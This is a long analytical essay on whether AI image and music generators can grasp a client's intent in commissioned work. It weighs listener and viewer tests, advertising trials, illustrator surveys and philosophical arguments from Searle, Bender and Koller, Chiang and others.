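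Music for advertising has to suit the brand as well as the mood. Stephen Arnold Music's *Human Versus Machine* describes an earlier test in which the company and the music-testing firm SoundOut checked 20 AI tracks against creative briefs, then compared consumers' responses to AI and human music. According to SHOOTonline, they found that human composers did better on emotional accuracy and appeal, especially for brands. Stephen Arnold Music sells music to brands, so independent testers should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on it.

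There is much less evidence on commissioned music than on images. Ji and colleagues used more than a thousand paid design jobs, while Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri used two briefs and one producer. In the three academic comparisons, no client decided whether to pay for a piece, and none of the music was for a game, a ceremony or a particular person, so they can't show how well a generator would handle, for example, a birthday song full of family jokes. Fišer and colleagues say they are working with professional composers on original pieces for a more direct comparison.

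### What musicians can use

Musicians performing a piece need a score they can play. *Text2Score* (2026) describes a system that writes sheet music from a text prompt. In its evaluation, 24 expert musicians rated scores from three AI systems on criteria including how closely the scores resembled professional work and whether a composer could use them with minimal edits. A score can do well on both and still be too hard for the musicians hired for the occasion.

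*Verifier-Guided Twelve-Tone Composition* (2026) checks scores against more specific instructions. Five composers and theorists judged whether each score had the requested number of voices, length in bars and contrast between high and low parts. A piece commissioned for an amateur choir would also need to suit what its members can sing, which the choir director may never have written down.

There has been less research on whether music generators suit working musicians. *MusGU+* (Ibáñez-Martínez, Serra and colleagues, 2026) calls the question underexplored and assesses ten systems on how easily musicians can adapt, use and control them. Control matters a lot in the kitchen scene, where the director may like everything about a cue except the four seconds under the brother's line.

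Two companies in the industry, Stephen Arnold Music and SoundOut, concluded that AI was useful for ideas and first drafts, but that professional composers should handle the refinement and emotional content. This division of labour would suit the kitchen scene quite well. A composer could generate ten versions of the father's tune in a few minutes, then decide which fragment to use and where it should start.

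The film composer Simon Franglen, who scored *Avatar: Fire and Ash*, was sceptical at a recent panel in Ghent. He asked how an algorithm could reproduce the emotion of hundreds of musicians playing together in one room, according to Фильм Про's *«Если вы не за столом, то вы в меню»*, a Russian report on the event. The report adds that studio bosses often care only about the budget. Franglen's objection is mainly about performance, and a director could partly meet it by hiring musicians to play a generated score. Someone would still have to decide when the musicians should play, for example by keeping them silent until a woman in the scene laughs.

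## What do the choices of audiences and buyers show?

Defenders of AI-generated art often point out, largely correctly, that most people can't tell it from human work and that clients already buy it. But audiences and clients choose art for many reasons, and only some of them relate to whether the maker understood a commission.

### Telling AI work from human work

In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander asked his readers to sort 50 pictures into human and AI work, and 11,000 people tried. *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, reports a median score of 60 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

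Readers relied heavily on style to judge whether a picture was made by a human or AI. If each style had been an even mix of the two, they would have called 75 per cent of the pictures in nineteenth-century styles human, compared with 31 per cent of the digital art. Most readers thought that the AI pictures in the Impressionist style were human work and that the only real Impressionist painting in the set, a village scene by Gauguin, was AI.

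The two pictures readers most often chose as their favourite were by AI, as were six of the ten most popular. Even among the 1,278 people who said they utterly loathed AI art, the top two and half of the top ten were by AI.

Alexander had picked strong examples, though. He excluded AI pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands, and avoided the glossy look that people associated with DALL-E. He also avoided human pictures that were easy to identify, such as those with legible writing. The test therefore poorly represented the AI pictures people usually saw in 2024. It may better represent today's, since newer generators make fewer of the errors he screened out.

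Professional artists averaged 66 per cent, or about three more pictures right than the average reader. Five people got 49 out of 50. Someone guessing would do that well about once in 20 trillion attempts, so these five were either very good at the test or recognised some of the pictures.

One artist who tried an early version explained how she could tell that a picture of a ruined gateway was made by AI. In real pictures, she said, "the details have logic to them". In this one, the paint looked worn, but she couldn't tell what it was a worn version of. The ornaments didn't resemble anything, and one column had a heavy lintel over a door while the matching column had a few arches that trailed off.

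Her complaint bears more directly on understanding than most of the scores do, because she asked whether each part of the picture was there for a reason. But she looked for those reasons inside the imagined building, and nobody had told her who wanted a picture of a gateway or why.

The same was true of the human works. One, a panel from about 1435, showed St Anthony tempted by a heap of gold, but someone has since scraped out the gold, so readers saw only a saint in a landscape. About 60 per cent took Ingres's *The Apotheosis of Homer* for AI, perhaps because the Greek lettering on its temple looks like gibberish in English. Other readers had some of the context. They correctly identified a picture of a warrior saint as human because they knew the war game Warhammer and could see that the symbols on the uniforms were accurate.

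In a reply to Alexander's post, the journalist Max Read objected that the quiz measures how people react to image files without any context, which isn't how people experience art. Lantz endorses this criticism in *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*. The objection is stronger for commissions, because readers had no brief to compare the pictures with and so couldn't have noticed a picture that was wrong for its purpose. A jungle of grinning animals would be wrong for the palliative ward, but it would pass Alexander's test if it were painted so well that everybody took it for human work.

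### The 97 per cent who couldn't tell

The best-known result for music comes from an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer (2025) announced that 97 per cent of them couldn't tell fully AI-generated music from human music. TRT World's *Humans no longer able to distinguish AI-generated music from human-made tracks* (2025) reports that each person heard two AI clips and one human clip. All three were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

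Oddly, the figure is much worse than guessing. The Independent describes the task as picking out the human song, and people who picked at random would fail only 67 per cent of the time. Perhaps listeners had to label each clip separately and passed only if all three labels were right. A listener who labels each clip human with probability *p*, whatever it sounds like, would then pass with probability *p*(1 − *p*)².

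| How a listener with no ability to tell might answer | Chance of passing | Chance of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of the three clips as human | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Labels each clip by tossing a coin | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Labels each clip human 80% of the time | 3.2% | 96.8% |

The last row matches the headline. If Deezer scored the test this way, the result may mostly show that people assume music is human unless something sounds wrong. Or the old recording may have misled nearly everyone, which is a risk in any test with only one human clip. Either way, the 97 per cent shouldn't be compared with Alexander's 60 per cent as if both measured the same ability.

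People also choose to listen to AI music. The Jerusalem Post reports that the AI band The Velvet Sundown had gained about a million monthly listeners on Spotify before people found out how its songs were made. The songs presumably suited whatever those listeners were doing, but streaming listeners find suitable songs themselves, by picking from an enormous catalogue and skipping whatever doesn't suit. A couple who commission a song for their wedding get only one, so its maker has to fit it to them.

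### What happens when people know

Experiments on labels keep the work the same and change what people believe about its maker. In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) showed people only AI-generated pictures and randomly labeled each one as made by a human or an AI. People rated the pictures labeled as human-made higher for liking, beauty, profundity and worth. The label affected ratings of profundity and worth more than ratings of liking and beauty.

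In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, Horton, White and Iyengar (2023) found a similar penalty across six experiments. People valued work labeled as AI-made less, even when they said they couldn't distinguish it from human work and even when they believed a person had collaborated on it.

Since the picture stays the same, the drop in ratings can't come from a failure of understanding in the work itself. That is a good reason not to tell assessors who made each picture. The label still matters, and not only as a source of prejudice, because a real audience often finds out how a picture was made. If families on the palliative ward learn that the hospital generated the mural in a minute, some may feel that nobody took any trouble over the place where their relatives are dying. The mural would then fail at part of its purpose.

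Sometimes the only problem with a work is that AI made it. *People are even using AI flyers to advertise art classes* (Foley, 2026) reports on the practice described in its title. Such a flyer could have the right date, a pleasant drawing of an easel and a sensible layout, and still put off the people most likely to want to learn to draw. A designer who thought about the audience would see this, though whoever decided to generate the flyer is at least as responsible for the mistake as the AI.

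In *Does an emotional connection to art really require a human artist?*, Demmer and colleagues (2023) studied whether people sense an intention behind a picture. They showed people abstract works by artists and by a computer, with labels that were sometimes false. Viewers reported feeling emotions and sensing an intention even with computer-made pictures, including some they believed a computer had made.

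A viewer's feeling that an AI mural "means something" doesn't show that the AI understood anything, because people get the same feeling from pictures made without any understanding. Nor does a viewer's lack of feeling show that the maker misunderstood the job. It would be more useful to ask viewers what they think the work is meant to do and compare their answers with what the client wanted. If visitors who know nothing of the brief think the palliative care mural is meant to amuse toddlers, something has gone wrong, whoever painted it.

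### Advertisements and the people they are for

Advertising offers better evidence because the people who respond to the work are the people it was made for. An advertiser wants people to click or buy and can count how many do, so nobody has to guess whether the client would have been satisfied.

In one of the largest comparisons, *The power of generative marketing*, Hartmann, Exner and Domdey (2025) used seven image generators to make 10,320 marketing pictures from 2,400 human-made ones. In 254,400 human ratings, AI pictures could beat the human ones on quality, realism and aesthetics. The researchers also gave freelancers and generators identical briefs, and the best AI pictures did very well on creativity, people's attitude to the advertisement and following the brief. They then ran banner advertisements online, which were displayed more than 173,000 times. An AI banner got a click rate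 up to 50 per cent higher than a human-made picture.

The human pictures in that last trial were professional stock photographs, whose photographers had not seen the advertiser's brief. So the trial shows that a picture made to order can beat a stock photograph, which a commissioned illustrator could presumably manage too. The comparison with freelancers is fairer on this point, but it relied on ratings instead of clicks.

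"Up to 50 per cent" also describes the best case, and the best of several banners will look good partly by luck. If a trial divided 173,000 impressions evenly among ten equally good banners, and half a per cent of viewers clicked, each banner would get about 86 clicks on average, give or take 9. The luckiest would typically finish about 17 per cent above the average. Luck on that scale wouldn't produce a 50 per cent lead by itself, but it could make a real lead look larger than it was.

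Even a real lead in clicks leaves out a good deal:

- People may click on a picture because it is strange, then leave without buying anything. Sales would be better evidence than clicks.
- An advertisement can sell well this week and make a brand look cheap over several years.
- The understanding may have come from the person who wrote the prompt.
- Most commissions have nothing like a click. A hospital could count how many patients stop to look at a mural, but the grinning jungle would probably win.

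Advertisers could fix part of this quite easily by running the paired-context test with customers as the judges. A company selling hearing aids might give a generator the same request twice, once with facts about people who are losing their hearing and once with facts about their grown-up children, to get a banner for each group. It would then show both banners to both groups and check whether each banner did better with the group it was made for.

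### Illustrators who lose work

Buyers have also been choosing AI over artists. In a 2026 survey of 549 illustrators by Britain's Association of Illustrators, a professional body, 46 per cent said they had lost work because a client chose generative AI, up from 32 per cent in 2025. These figures come from *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), a report in the Beijing newspaper 新京报.

| What illustrators reported in 2026 | Share |
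|---|---|
| Lost work because a client chose AI | 46% |
| Received AI images in a client's brief or mood board | 62% |
| Had a client ask them to copy, alter or redraw an AI image | 36% |
| Came under pressure to accept lower fees | 31% |
| Had a client ask for faster delivery | 27% |

Of those who could estimate their losses over twelve months, more than half put them at £2,500 or more, and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more.

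The sample may overstate the problem. The Association of Illustrators introduced the questionnaire with an open call, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, and told illustrators that their answers would support campaigns and talks with government. It also asked people unaffected by AI to reply, but illustrators who had lost work to AI had more reason to do so. The rise from 32 to 46 per cent could also be partly due to different people replying.

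In 2024, a quarter of illustrators surveyed by the Society of Authors had lost work to AI, according to The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems*. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that 58 per cent of British photographers surveyed had lost work to AI by January 2026. Those photographers also reported a 10 per cent rise in income, so someone can lose jobs to AI and still earn more.

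The figures include anyone who lost even one job, so they don't mean that AI now does 46 per cent of illustration. They also come from illustrators, who may not know why a client went elsewhere. In its report, the association warns against blaming AI for everything, since a weak economy and years of shrinking creative budgets have also hurt illustrators.

Losing work to AI seems to be a poor measure of how well an illustrator interprets briefs. Among illustrators who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60 per cent had lost work to AI, compared with 36 per cent of the others. The first group is unlikely to be that much worse at understanding clients. More likely, the two groups differ in the kinds of job they get, or in how easily a client can drop them.

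### Why a client might buy the worse picture

A client can choose AI even if they think an illustrator would understand the job better. Suppose a magazine needs a picture for an article about bereavement. The editor thinks an illustrator's picture would be worth £900 to the magazine and a generated one £600, because the illustrator would read the article and find an image that suits it better than a cliché such as a wilting rose. The figures in this example are invented.

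| | Illustrator | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the picture to the magazine | £900 | £600 |
| Cost, including the editor's time | £400 | £20 |
| Net benefit | £500 | £580 |
| Net benefit if readers' complaints about AI would cost £100 | £500 | £480 |
| Net benefit if the picture has to be ready tonight and the illustrator needs a week | Nothing | £580 |

An editor might buy a generated picture because it is cheaper, switch to an illustrator's picture when complaints are likely, and switch back when the deadline is that night. Neither the pictures nor the editor's opinion of them has changed, so someone who saw only the purchases couldn't tell which picture the editor thought was better.

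Plenty of evidence shows that price and speed matter. Besides the British figures on fees and deadlines, The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* reports that Japanese clients have been pushing for lower fees and shorter deadlines, often while requiring artists to use AI tools. In a different Japanese survey, reported in The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*, 22 per cent of creators said AI had reduced their income over the past year. The reason they gave most often, at 40 per cent, was that clients had replaced orders with AI. Losing work to competitors who used AI came second, at 24 per cent, but that work still went to people, who may have understood the client well.

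Reputation mostly favours human artists. In Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration*, the illustrator Ollie Hirst says that clients who used AI images have met a huge backlash, and he urges people to call out any brand that does so. AI Central's *The Market for Imperfection* found that some illustrators and agencies did well in 2025 because buyers wanted work with visible brushstrokes. These buyers were paying for evidence that a person made the work. They may also have been getting better interpretation, but visible brushstrokes don't prove that, because a painter can also misunderstand a brief.

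The purchases show at least that clients who used generated pictures thought them good enough for the job at that price, a judgment that would have been rare in 2022. This fits the finding of Ji and colleagues that annotators would accept the best generator's work on most small paid jobs. But some jobs need hardly any interpretation, and clients probably move these to AI first. The illustrators' survey doesn't separate them out, and counts a lost spot drawing of a teapot the same as a lost picture-book commission.

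Something similar may be happening where there are no clients. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a Japanese site where illustrators post their work. After AI images arrived, illustrators cut their uploads most if they drew characters from the franchises that attracted the most AI images, such as Pokémon. They also spread their work over more franchises and avoided the tags that AI images favoured. AI was competing through volume on subjects whose look is already widely known, which did not require understanding a client.

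Buyers don't always know what they are buying, either. May (2026), in *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*, reports on a survey of 1,033 creative workers by Envato, which sells design materials. It found that 58 per cent used AI every day, and over half didn't tell their clients. A client who praises how well an illustrator understood the brief may be praising a generator's first attempt, or the illustrator's repeated corrections of it. Clients' satisfaction with human artists therefore doesn't reliably show that humans understand context and intent better than AI does.

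Market figures can't separate the effect of interpretation on buyers' choices from the effects of price, delivery time and knowing who made the work. To isolate it, clients would have to compare an AI-generated work and a human one without knowing which was which, with both at the same price and ready on the same day.

### Paying an artist to copy the machine

More than a third of the British illustrators had received requests to copy, alter or redraw an AI image. Corrêa de Brito (2026) reports in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* that they include comics artists, who have lost jobs to AI and also found work redrawing or refining its output.

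These requests are ambiguous evidence because the 36 per cent figure combines requests made for different reasons. If a publisher asks an illustrator to redo an AI cover because the heroine looks cheerful at her own trial, the generator misread the story, and the publisher is paying for a better reading. If the heroine has six fingers, the generator drew badly. If the publisher likes the picture but fears complaints or wants clearer copyright, the generator may have understood the job well enough.

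Private customers seem to have a different motive. TechRadar's *People are now paying real artists to recreate AI-generated art*, published on 4 December 2026, describes people who pay professionals to remake images, music and designs they made with AI. One company, Art & See, helps customers turn AI images into physical art. Some customers are already happy with the AI version but still want a person to be involved in making it.

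For those customers, the generator has evidently produced something they want. That counts slightly in its favour, though they had probably tried several prompts and kept the picture they liked, and people may also adjust what they want to fit an attractive picture. The painter needs little skill in reading a client, because the customer supplies a finished picture to follow. The customer is buying the painter's work and the knowledge that a person did it. Makridis points out in *Creative work in the age of generative AI* that if audiences value human-made work, reliable proof of who made it will matter economically. That proof may be most of what these customers are paying for.

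An AI image can also make an artist's job harder when it is part of the brief, as it had been for 62 per cent of the illustrators. Suppose the hospital manager, instead of writing "something bright", sends the muralist a generated picture of a sunlit jungle with a toucan, a waterfall and a small boat. The muralist knew that the email left almost everything open, but the picture specifies hundreds of details, most of which the manager never thought about. The muralist has to work out whether the manager wants the toucan, wants only the sunlight, or has grown fond of the first picture that came up. Asking is still the best way to find out.

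## Can a system understand a client's intent without intentions of its own?

A muralist who asks whether the manager really wants the toucan is trying to find out what the manager has in mind. Some philosophers think a generator could never do this, however well its murals suited their wards, because it means nothing by what it makes. Others think a generator that reliably produces suitable murals has all the understanding a commission requires. Part of this disagreement comes from the old distinction between functional understanding and intention in the full sense. But some of the arguments also imply that generators will make particular mistakes, so test results can count for or against them.

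### Searle's Chinese room

The most famous argument against machine understanding starts with a task similar to reading a client's brief. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) discusses a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out without paying. Readers infer that he didn't eat it, although that isn't in the story. The program could draw such inferences too, and enthusiasts said that it literally understood the story.

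Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and some questions. He follows the rules and passes out symbols that happen to be excellent answers. He is doing what the computer does, and he has no idea that the story is about a hamburger. The argument runs:

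1. A program works on symbols purely by their form.
2. A person could follow any such program without understanding what the symbols mean.
3. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

Searle holds that the program lacks intentionality, the philosophers' word for the way a thought is about something. Beliefs, hopes and intentions all have it. If he is right, a generator has no intentions and no beliefs about dying patients.

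The usual answer is that Searle is only one component, and the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle replies that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him. He still wouldn't understand Chinese, he argues, so no part of him could. This inference seems weak, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. The lens of an eye is transparent, for example, but the person isn't. Searle also says that the part of him that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle follows which, but whether it knows more than that is the point in dispute.

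Giving the system a camera doesn't help, in his view, because the camera only sends in more symbols. For the same reason, photographs of the corridor would make no difference.

Searle grants perfect answers at the outset, so even a perfect mural could not count against his argument. He would attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a person, but only until he learned that a formal program ran it. He allows that a machine with the brain's causal powers could understand, and he considers it an empirical question which materials have those powers. The relevant evidence would therefore come from a science of how brains produce understanding. The argument also gives a hospital no reason to expect a bad mural, since the room's answers are flawless.

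### Meaning, form and an octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make an argument with more practical consequences. They define meaning as a relation *M* between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke:

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

Here *E* is the set of expressions, *I* is the set of intents, and *M* contains the pairs that go together. "Something bright" goes with at least two intents, one for each ward. To understand an expression is to retrieve the right intent, much as a hearer does in Grice's account. Their case against language models is then:

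1. Meaning connects language to something outside language.
2. A model trained only to predict text gets only the form of language.
3. Form alone carries too little information for anyone to learn the connection.
4. So such a model can't learn meaning.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two people on separate islands chat by telegraph. An octopus taps the underwater cable, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk, and when the other islander describes her new coconut catapult, "Cool idea, great job!" is a good enough reply. But when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it can't connect the word "stick" to actual sticks.

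Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a 2019 language model, the bear question, and it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models can give sensible advice. That doesn't refute Bender and Koller's argument, because these models have learned from pictures and people's ratings as well as text.

The best reply is that the argument doesn't cover image generators, which train on pictures paired with captions. Bender and Koller accept that such data could teach meaning to the extent that it represents what speakers intended. A caption connects the word "jungle" to pictures of jungles, but it rarely records why a hospital wanted one. A narrower version of the argument therefore survives: generators should do worst when the right picture depends on a purpose that captions leave out. The paired-context test could confirm or refute this.

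Under their definition, someone who understands a brief has to recover the client's intent, but doesn't need a further intention of their own.

### Chiang on choices

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang is more concerned with what it takes to make art. The argument of Chiang (2024), in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, is roughly this:

1. Art comes from a great many choices, small ones as well as large, that someone makes in order to communicate.
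2. A person who types a prompt makes few of them.
3. The program fills in the rest by averaging or imitating other people's choices, and has no wish to communicate.
4. So the result isn't art.

Chiang roughly estimates that a ten-thousand-word story involves ten thousand choices and a hundred-word prompt involves about a hundred. A manager who commissions a mural by emailing a painter "something bright" makes even fewer choices, but the mural can still be art because the painter makes the rest. Chiang's argument therefore depends on what the program does with the choices the prompt leaves open.

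Part of that is testable. If a generator is asked to depict a different ward and suitably changes details that nobody mentioned, such as the height of the figures, it isn't simply using one average for every hospital. But this wouldn't show that it wants to communicate. Chiang points out that ChatGPT can produce the words "I am happy to see you" without being happy to see anyone.

*Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art* (2024) agrees that the programs lack intention, but argues that Chiang leaves no room for the many ways people might use them. This is a little unfair, because Chiang discusses the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images to get 20 for an exhibition, and says that someone with very fine control over a generator could deserve to be called an artist. Chiang doubts that companies want to sell a tool that takes months of work. Today's tools, which accept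 sketches and long series of edits, are somewhat closer to offering that control.

Chiang maintained his position in later remarks published by TU Dresden, where he described art as "a concentrated form of intention", which he thinks can't come from turning small inputs into big outputs.

### Does a maker need to have grieved?

Another objection is that a work can fit grief only if its maker knows what grief is like, and a generator has never lost anyone. Matravers, in *There's no such thing as AI art*, adds that an AI, unlike a human artist, has nothing at stake in its decisions.

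Artists often make a similar argument. In *What does AI understand about fine art?* (Wang, 2025), ChatGPT made pictures based on three artists' statements and recent work, and the artists then gave their opinions. Mei-Tsen Chen, who paints maps of cities from her own life, called hers "disappointingly simplistic" and said that AI can't feel trauma or memory as people do. Peter Zimmermann, who pours coloured resin onto canvas, called his "naive", partly because it lacked the resin's reflections. Having experienced loss wouldn't have helped AI reproduce resin on a screen. All three artists also knew that AI had made the pictures and were judging imitations of their own work, so their opinions are weak evidence about whether AI would need to feel grief to portray it.

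The obvious reply is that people who paint for a palliative ward haven't experienced death either. They visit, listen and ask questions, and much of what bereaved people know is in books that language models learn from. Thorsten Botz-Bornstein, in the journal issue introduced by Michna (2023), *Art, Aesthetics, and Artificial Intelligence*, warns that artists who put their feelings into a work too directly can be bad artists, and he thinks good art can contain little feeling. But he argues that computers can't combine thinking and feeling in one activity, as the painter Piet Mondrian said artists do. It is hard to see how anyone could tell from a finished mural whether its maker had combined them.

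The claim about grief is easier to check. Researchers could give the same files to artists who have lost someone close and artists who haven't, and have families judge the results blind. If the bereaved artists did better on memorials but not on logos, that would show that experience matters. In the nearest existing result, listeners recognised grief in Suno's music almost as often as in human music, but this is weak evidence because sad music can be wrong for a funeral.

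Having something at stake may matter for a more practical reason. A painter who gets the ward wrong can lose the fee and the next job, so they have good reason to call the client first. An image generator can't lose income, but its developers can, and they can train it to ask first.

### The pull towards the conventional

The digital culture theorist Lev Manovich, writing for Art Basel in 2023, argued that neural networks learn common patterns but not rare ones, which makes them better at conventional work than at anything unique. He often asked for strange or absurd scenes and got commonplace ones. If a commission needs something unusual, the generator will tend not to produce it.

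But the convention isn't simply an average. When Manovich typed only "sky", Midjourney produced huge swirling clouds in rich colours, which look quite different from an average of sky photographs. He compares such defaults to kitsch, which shows an emotionally charged subject that everyone recognises at once, without adding to their associations with it. A boat sailing into the sunset fits this description.

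But clients often want something conventional, and Manovich himself calls the output fully "professional". He also quotes an estimate that half of all artworks commissioned in the sixteenth century were copies. The tendency toward conventional work does harm only on jobs like the palliative corridor.

This argument is the easiest to test, and the finding that generators trailed award winners on originality gives it some support. But Manovich was using the tools of 2023, and better training could make generators less conventional, so the argument doesn't show that a system without intentions must be conventional.

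### The functional view and its critics

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whether neurons or transistors play that role. Someone who takes a functional view of commissions needn't go that far. They need only argue:

1. A client needs a work that suits the situation, including the parts left unsaid.
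2. Understanding a commission is whatever enables a maker to produce such works reliably in situations it hasn't met before.
3. A system could have that ability without intending anything.
4. So it could understand a commission without intentions of its own.

Repeated tests on new paired briefs would show whether a particular system has the ability. No experiment can establish the second premise, because it is a proposal about what the word "understand" should mean.

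Critics reject that proposal. In *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Thomson-Jones (2026) argues that the rules of generative AI model certain functions of agency but can't produce real agency. The difference between a model and the real thing matters for a storm, since a simulated one produces no rain, but it matters less for a calculator, since a simulated one still gives correct sums. Reading a brief seems closer to the calculator case, at least if the client only wants a suitable mural.

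Helliwell (2026) argues in *Can AI Create with flair?* that AI can have "flair". The philosopher Berys Gaut holds that creativity requires flair as well as value and originality, and that AI can't be creative because it lacks flair.

AI agents make the question harder because they plan, check drafts and change course. Hermerén, in *Art and Artificial Intelligence*, uses Margaret Boden's distinction between the autonomy of a self-organising system, which can adapt and surprise its programmer, and human freedom, which also involves motives, plans and reasoning about alternatives. An agent that rejects its own draft because of a boat has the first kind of autonomy. It may also have a little of the second, depending on why it rejected the boat.

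One could test for a modest sort of purpose by telling the agent that a technician will remove any water from the finished picture. If the agent then stops avoiding water but still avoids other things that might upset patients, it was probably avoiding water for the patients' sake. If it keeps avoiding water, it may just be following a habit. Neither result would change Searle's mind, but a client could learn something from either one.

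### Borrowing a person's intention

A work can carry the intention of someone who didn't execute it. A sculptor who sends a model to a foundry, for example, doesn't need the foundry to mean anything by the bronze. Perhaps the same is true of generators. If someone orders a generated mural to comfort patients, the mural can carry that person's intention without the generator having one of its own.

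In *An open letter to Pope Leo XIV in defence of AI-generated art* (2026), the artist Yavuz responds to the pope's claim of an "ontological difference" between art and what machines generate. Yavuz argues that people choose how far to control their tools, and gives the example of Jon Rafman, who made a body of work from Google Street View screenshots. Rafman supplied the artistic purpose that the cameras lacked. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) considers a similar argument for laws drafted by AI, in which the text would take its intention from the people operating the system. It also considers the alternative that making law never required intention.

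A single short prompt may contain little intent for a system to borrow. The philosopher Ted Nannicelli compares popular image generators to Polaroid cameras, which most people use by pressing a button, without meaning to make art. Vlaad (2026) replies in *Art, Authorship, and Artificial Intelligence* that Andy Warhol exhibited Polaroids, and that even choosing one prompt and keeping one picture is an intentional act, though a minimal one.

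Vlaad is probably right about that, but it doesn't help much with a commission. A foundry works from a finished model, so the sculptor has already settled the details. A painter's assistant with loose instructions has to settle some of them, which requires understanding the job. The manager wants to comfort patients but has never thought about boats. A borrowed intention can explain why the mural counts as the manager's project, but not who worked out that it shouldn't include a boat.

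The manager can test this by writing down everything the mural should do and avoid before seeing any pictures. If the generator includes suitable details that aren't on the list for one ward after another, the manager didn't supply them.

### Hertzmann on art and people

Aaron Hertzmann, a scientist and artist at Adobe Research, thinks the question of who is an artist has little to do with ability. His argument, as he explained it to Bauman (2026), in *Aaron Hertzmann on Caring about People*, is short:

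1. Art grew out of people's relationships with other people.
2. Computers are not people.
3. So computers are not artists.

Hertzmann points out that computers have made amazing pictures for decades without anyone accepting them as artists, so skill can't be what makes something an artist. He says his dog is more of a person than any computer, and could be an artist if she cared about aesthetic objects. By this reasoning, a generator that made perfectly suitable murals for every hospital ward still wouldn't be an artist. His argument can therefore count against AI authorship without settling how well AI can meet a client's needs.

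Agents can now hold conversations and remember people, but Hertzmann says this behaviour isn't enough to make them social, since people briefly took Eliza, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s, to be alive. Botto, an image-making system with more independence than most, doesn't persuade him either, because it can't decide it is sick of human input and will do things differently.

He does expect people to accept agents as artists if they start treating them as people, a prospect that scares him. So the relevant evidence is how people treat machines, not how good the machines' pictures are. This makes his position slightly awkward, because people could be as wrong about a future agent as they were about Eliza.

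The argument also matters less for some jobs than others. Hertzmann says that art means something different in a gallery than in professional design. Baxandall's description of a painting as the deposit of a social relationship fits a Florentine altarpiece better than it fits a car headrest poster.

### Does a work mean what its maker intended?

Suppose the meadow mural has an empty path that disappears over a hill. The painter included it because patients used to walk behind the hospital, but a visitor might see it as an image of death. If an AI generated the mural, perhaps nobody meant anything by the path. What it means then depends on how far a maker's intent determines a work's meaning, which people disputed long before AI art.

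In *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946), the critic W. K. Wimsatt and the philosopher Monroe Beardsley argued that an author's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging a poem. If the poet succeeded, the poem itself shows what the poet was trying to do. If not, a statement in a diary can't supply the missing meaning. They made an exception for practical messages, which succeed only if the reader infers what the writer intended. A client's brief for a mural is a practical message, so the artist may need to work out what the client intended, even if viewers can judge the mural without knowing what the artist intended.

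Actual intentionalists think that the maker's intention fixes the meaning. In the extreme version Vlaad describes, "the apple is red" means that the banana is yellow if that is what the author intended. In moderate versions, the intention fixes the meaning only if the words could have that meaning. In Jerrold Levinson's hypothetical intentionalism, the meaning is the best hypothesis an informed audience would form about what the actual author intended, even if the author intended something else. A variant replaces the actual author with an imagined, ideal one.

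These theories are mainly about literature, but they carry over to the path fairly easily.

| View | The painter's path | The generated path |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions fix the meaning (Beardsley) | What such a path conventionally suggests | The same |
| The maker's intention fixes it | The patients' old walk, if the picture can bear that meaning | Nothing, unless a person meant something by it |
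| The best hypothesis about the actual maker fixes it (Levinson) | The walk, if informed viewers would infer it | Nothing, unless the prompter counts as the maker |
| The best hypothesis about an imagined maker fixes it | Whatever an ideal painter would most plausibly have meant | The same, if viewers imagine the same painter |

Under one moderate form of intentionalism, convention determines a work's meaning when the maker's intention does not, so convention would always determine the meaning of a work without a maker.

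Vlaad thinks AI texts have curators instead of authors, and prefers to explain their meaning through an imagined author. Vlaad argues that convention can't be enough because some works mean something that no single passage conveys. One example is Caroline Bergvall's *Via*, which follows the original opening of Dante's *Inferno* with 47 English translations and, taken as a whole, is about translation. But Bergvall chose and arranged those translations, so her actual intention is enough to explain the meaning. The case for imagining an author would be stronger with a text that nobody had selected or arranged.

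*Mimesis, Poiesis, and Imagination* (2025) attributes any symbolic depth in AI-generated pictures of Bible stories to the observer. It also reports a rival view that the "intent" is in the work itself. An experiment could test which view better describes how people interpret pictures, but not which view is correct.

For the hospital, the choice matters less than it seems. If patients see death in the path, the painter's innocent intention won't comfort them.

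### Two identical murals

Suppose the hospital has two identical meadow murals. A painter designed one after spending an afternoon on the palliative ward, and left out a pond because the ward sister said water upset some patients. The manager made the other by typing "calm meadow for a hospital corridor" into an image generator and keeping the first picture.

| Position | What differs | Why the hospital might care |
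|---|---|---|
| Searle | The painter understood the sister's words, and the program understood nothing | No reason that concerns how the mural works on the wall |
| Bender and Koller | The painter recovered an intent that the prompt didn't convey | The next brief may depend on a fact like the pond |
| Chiang | The painter chose the details to communicate with someone | Families may want a person to have taken trouble |
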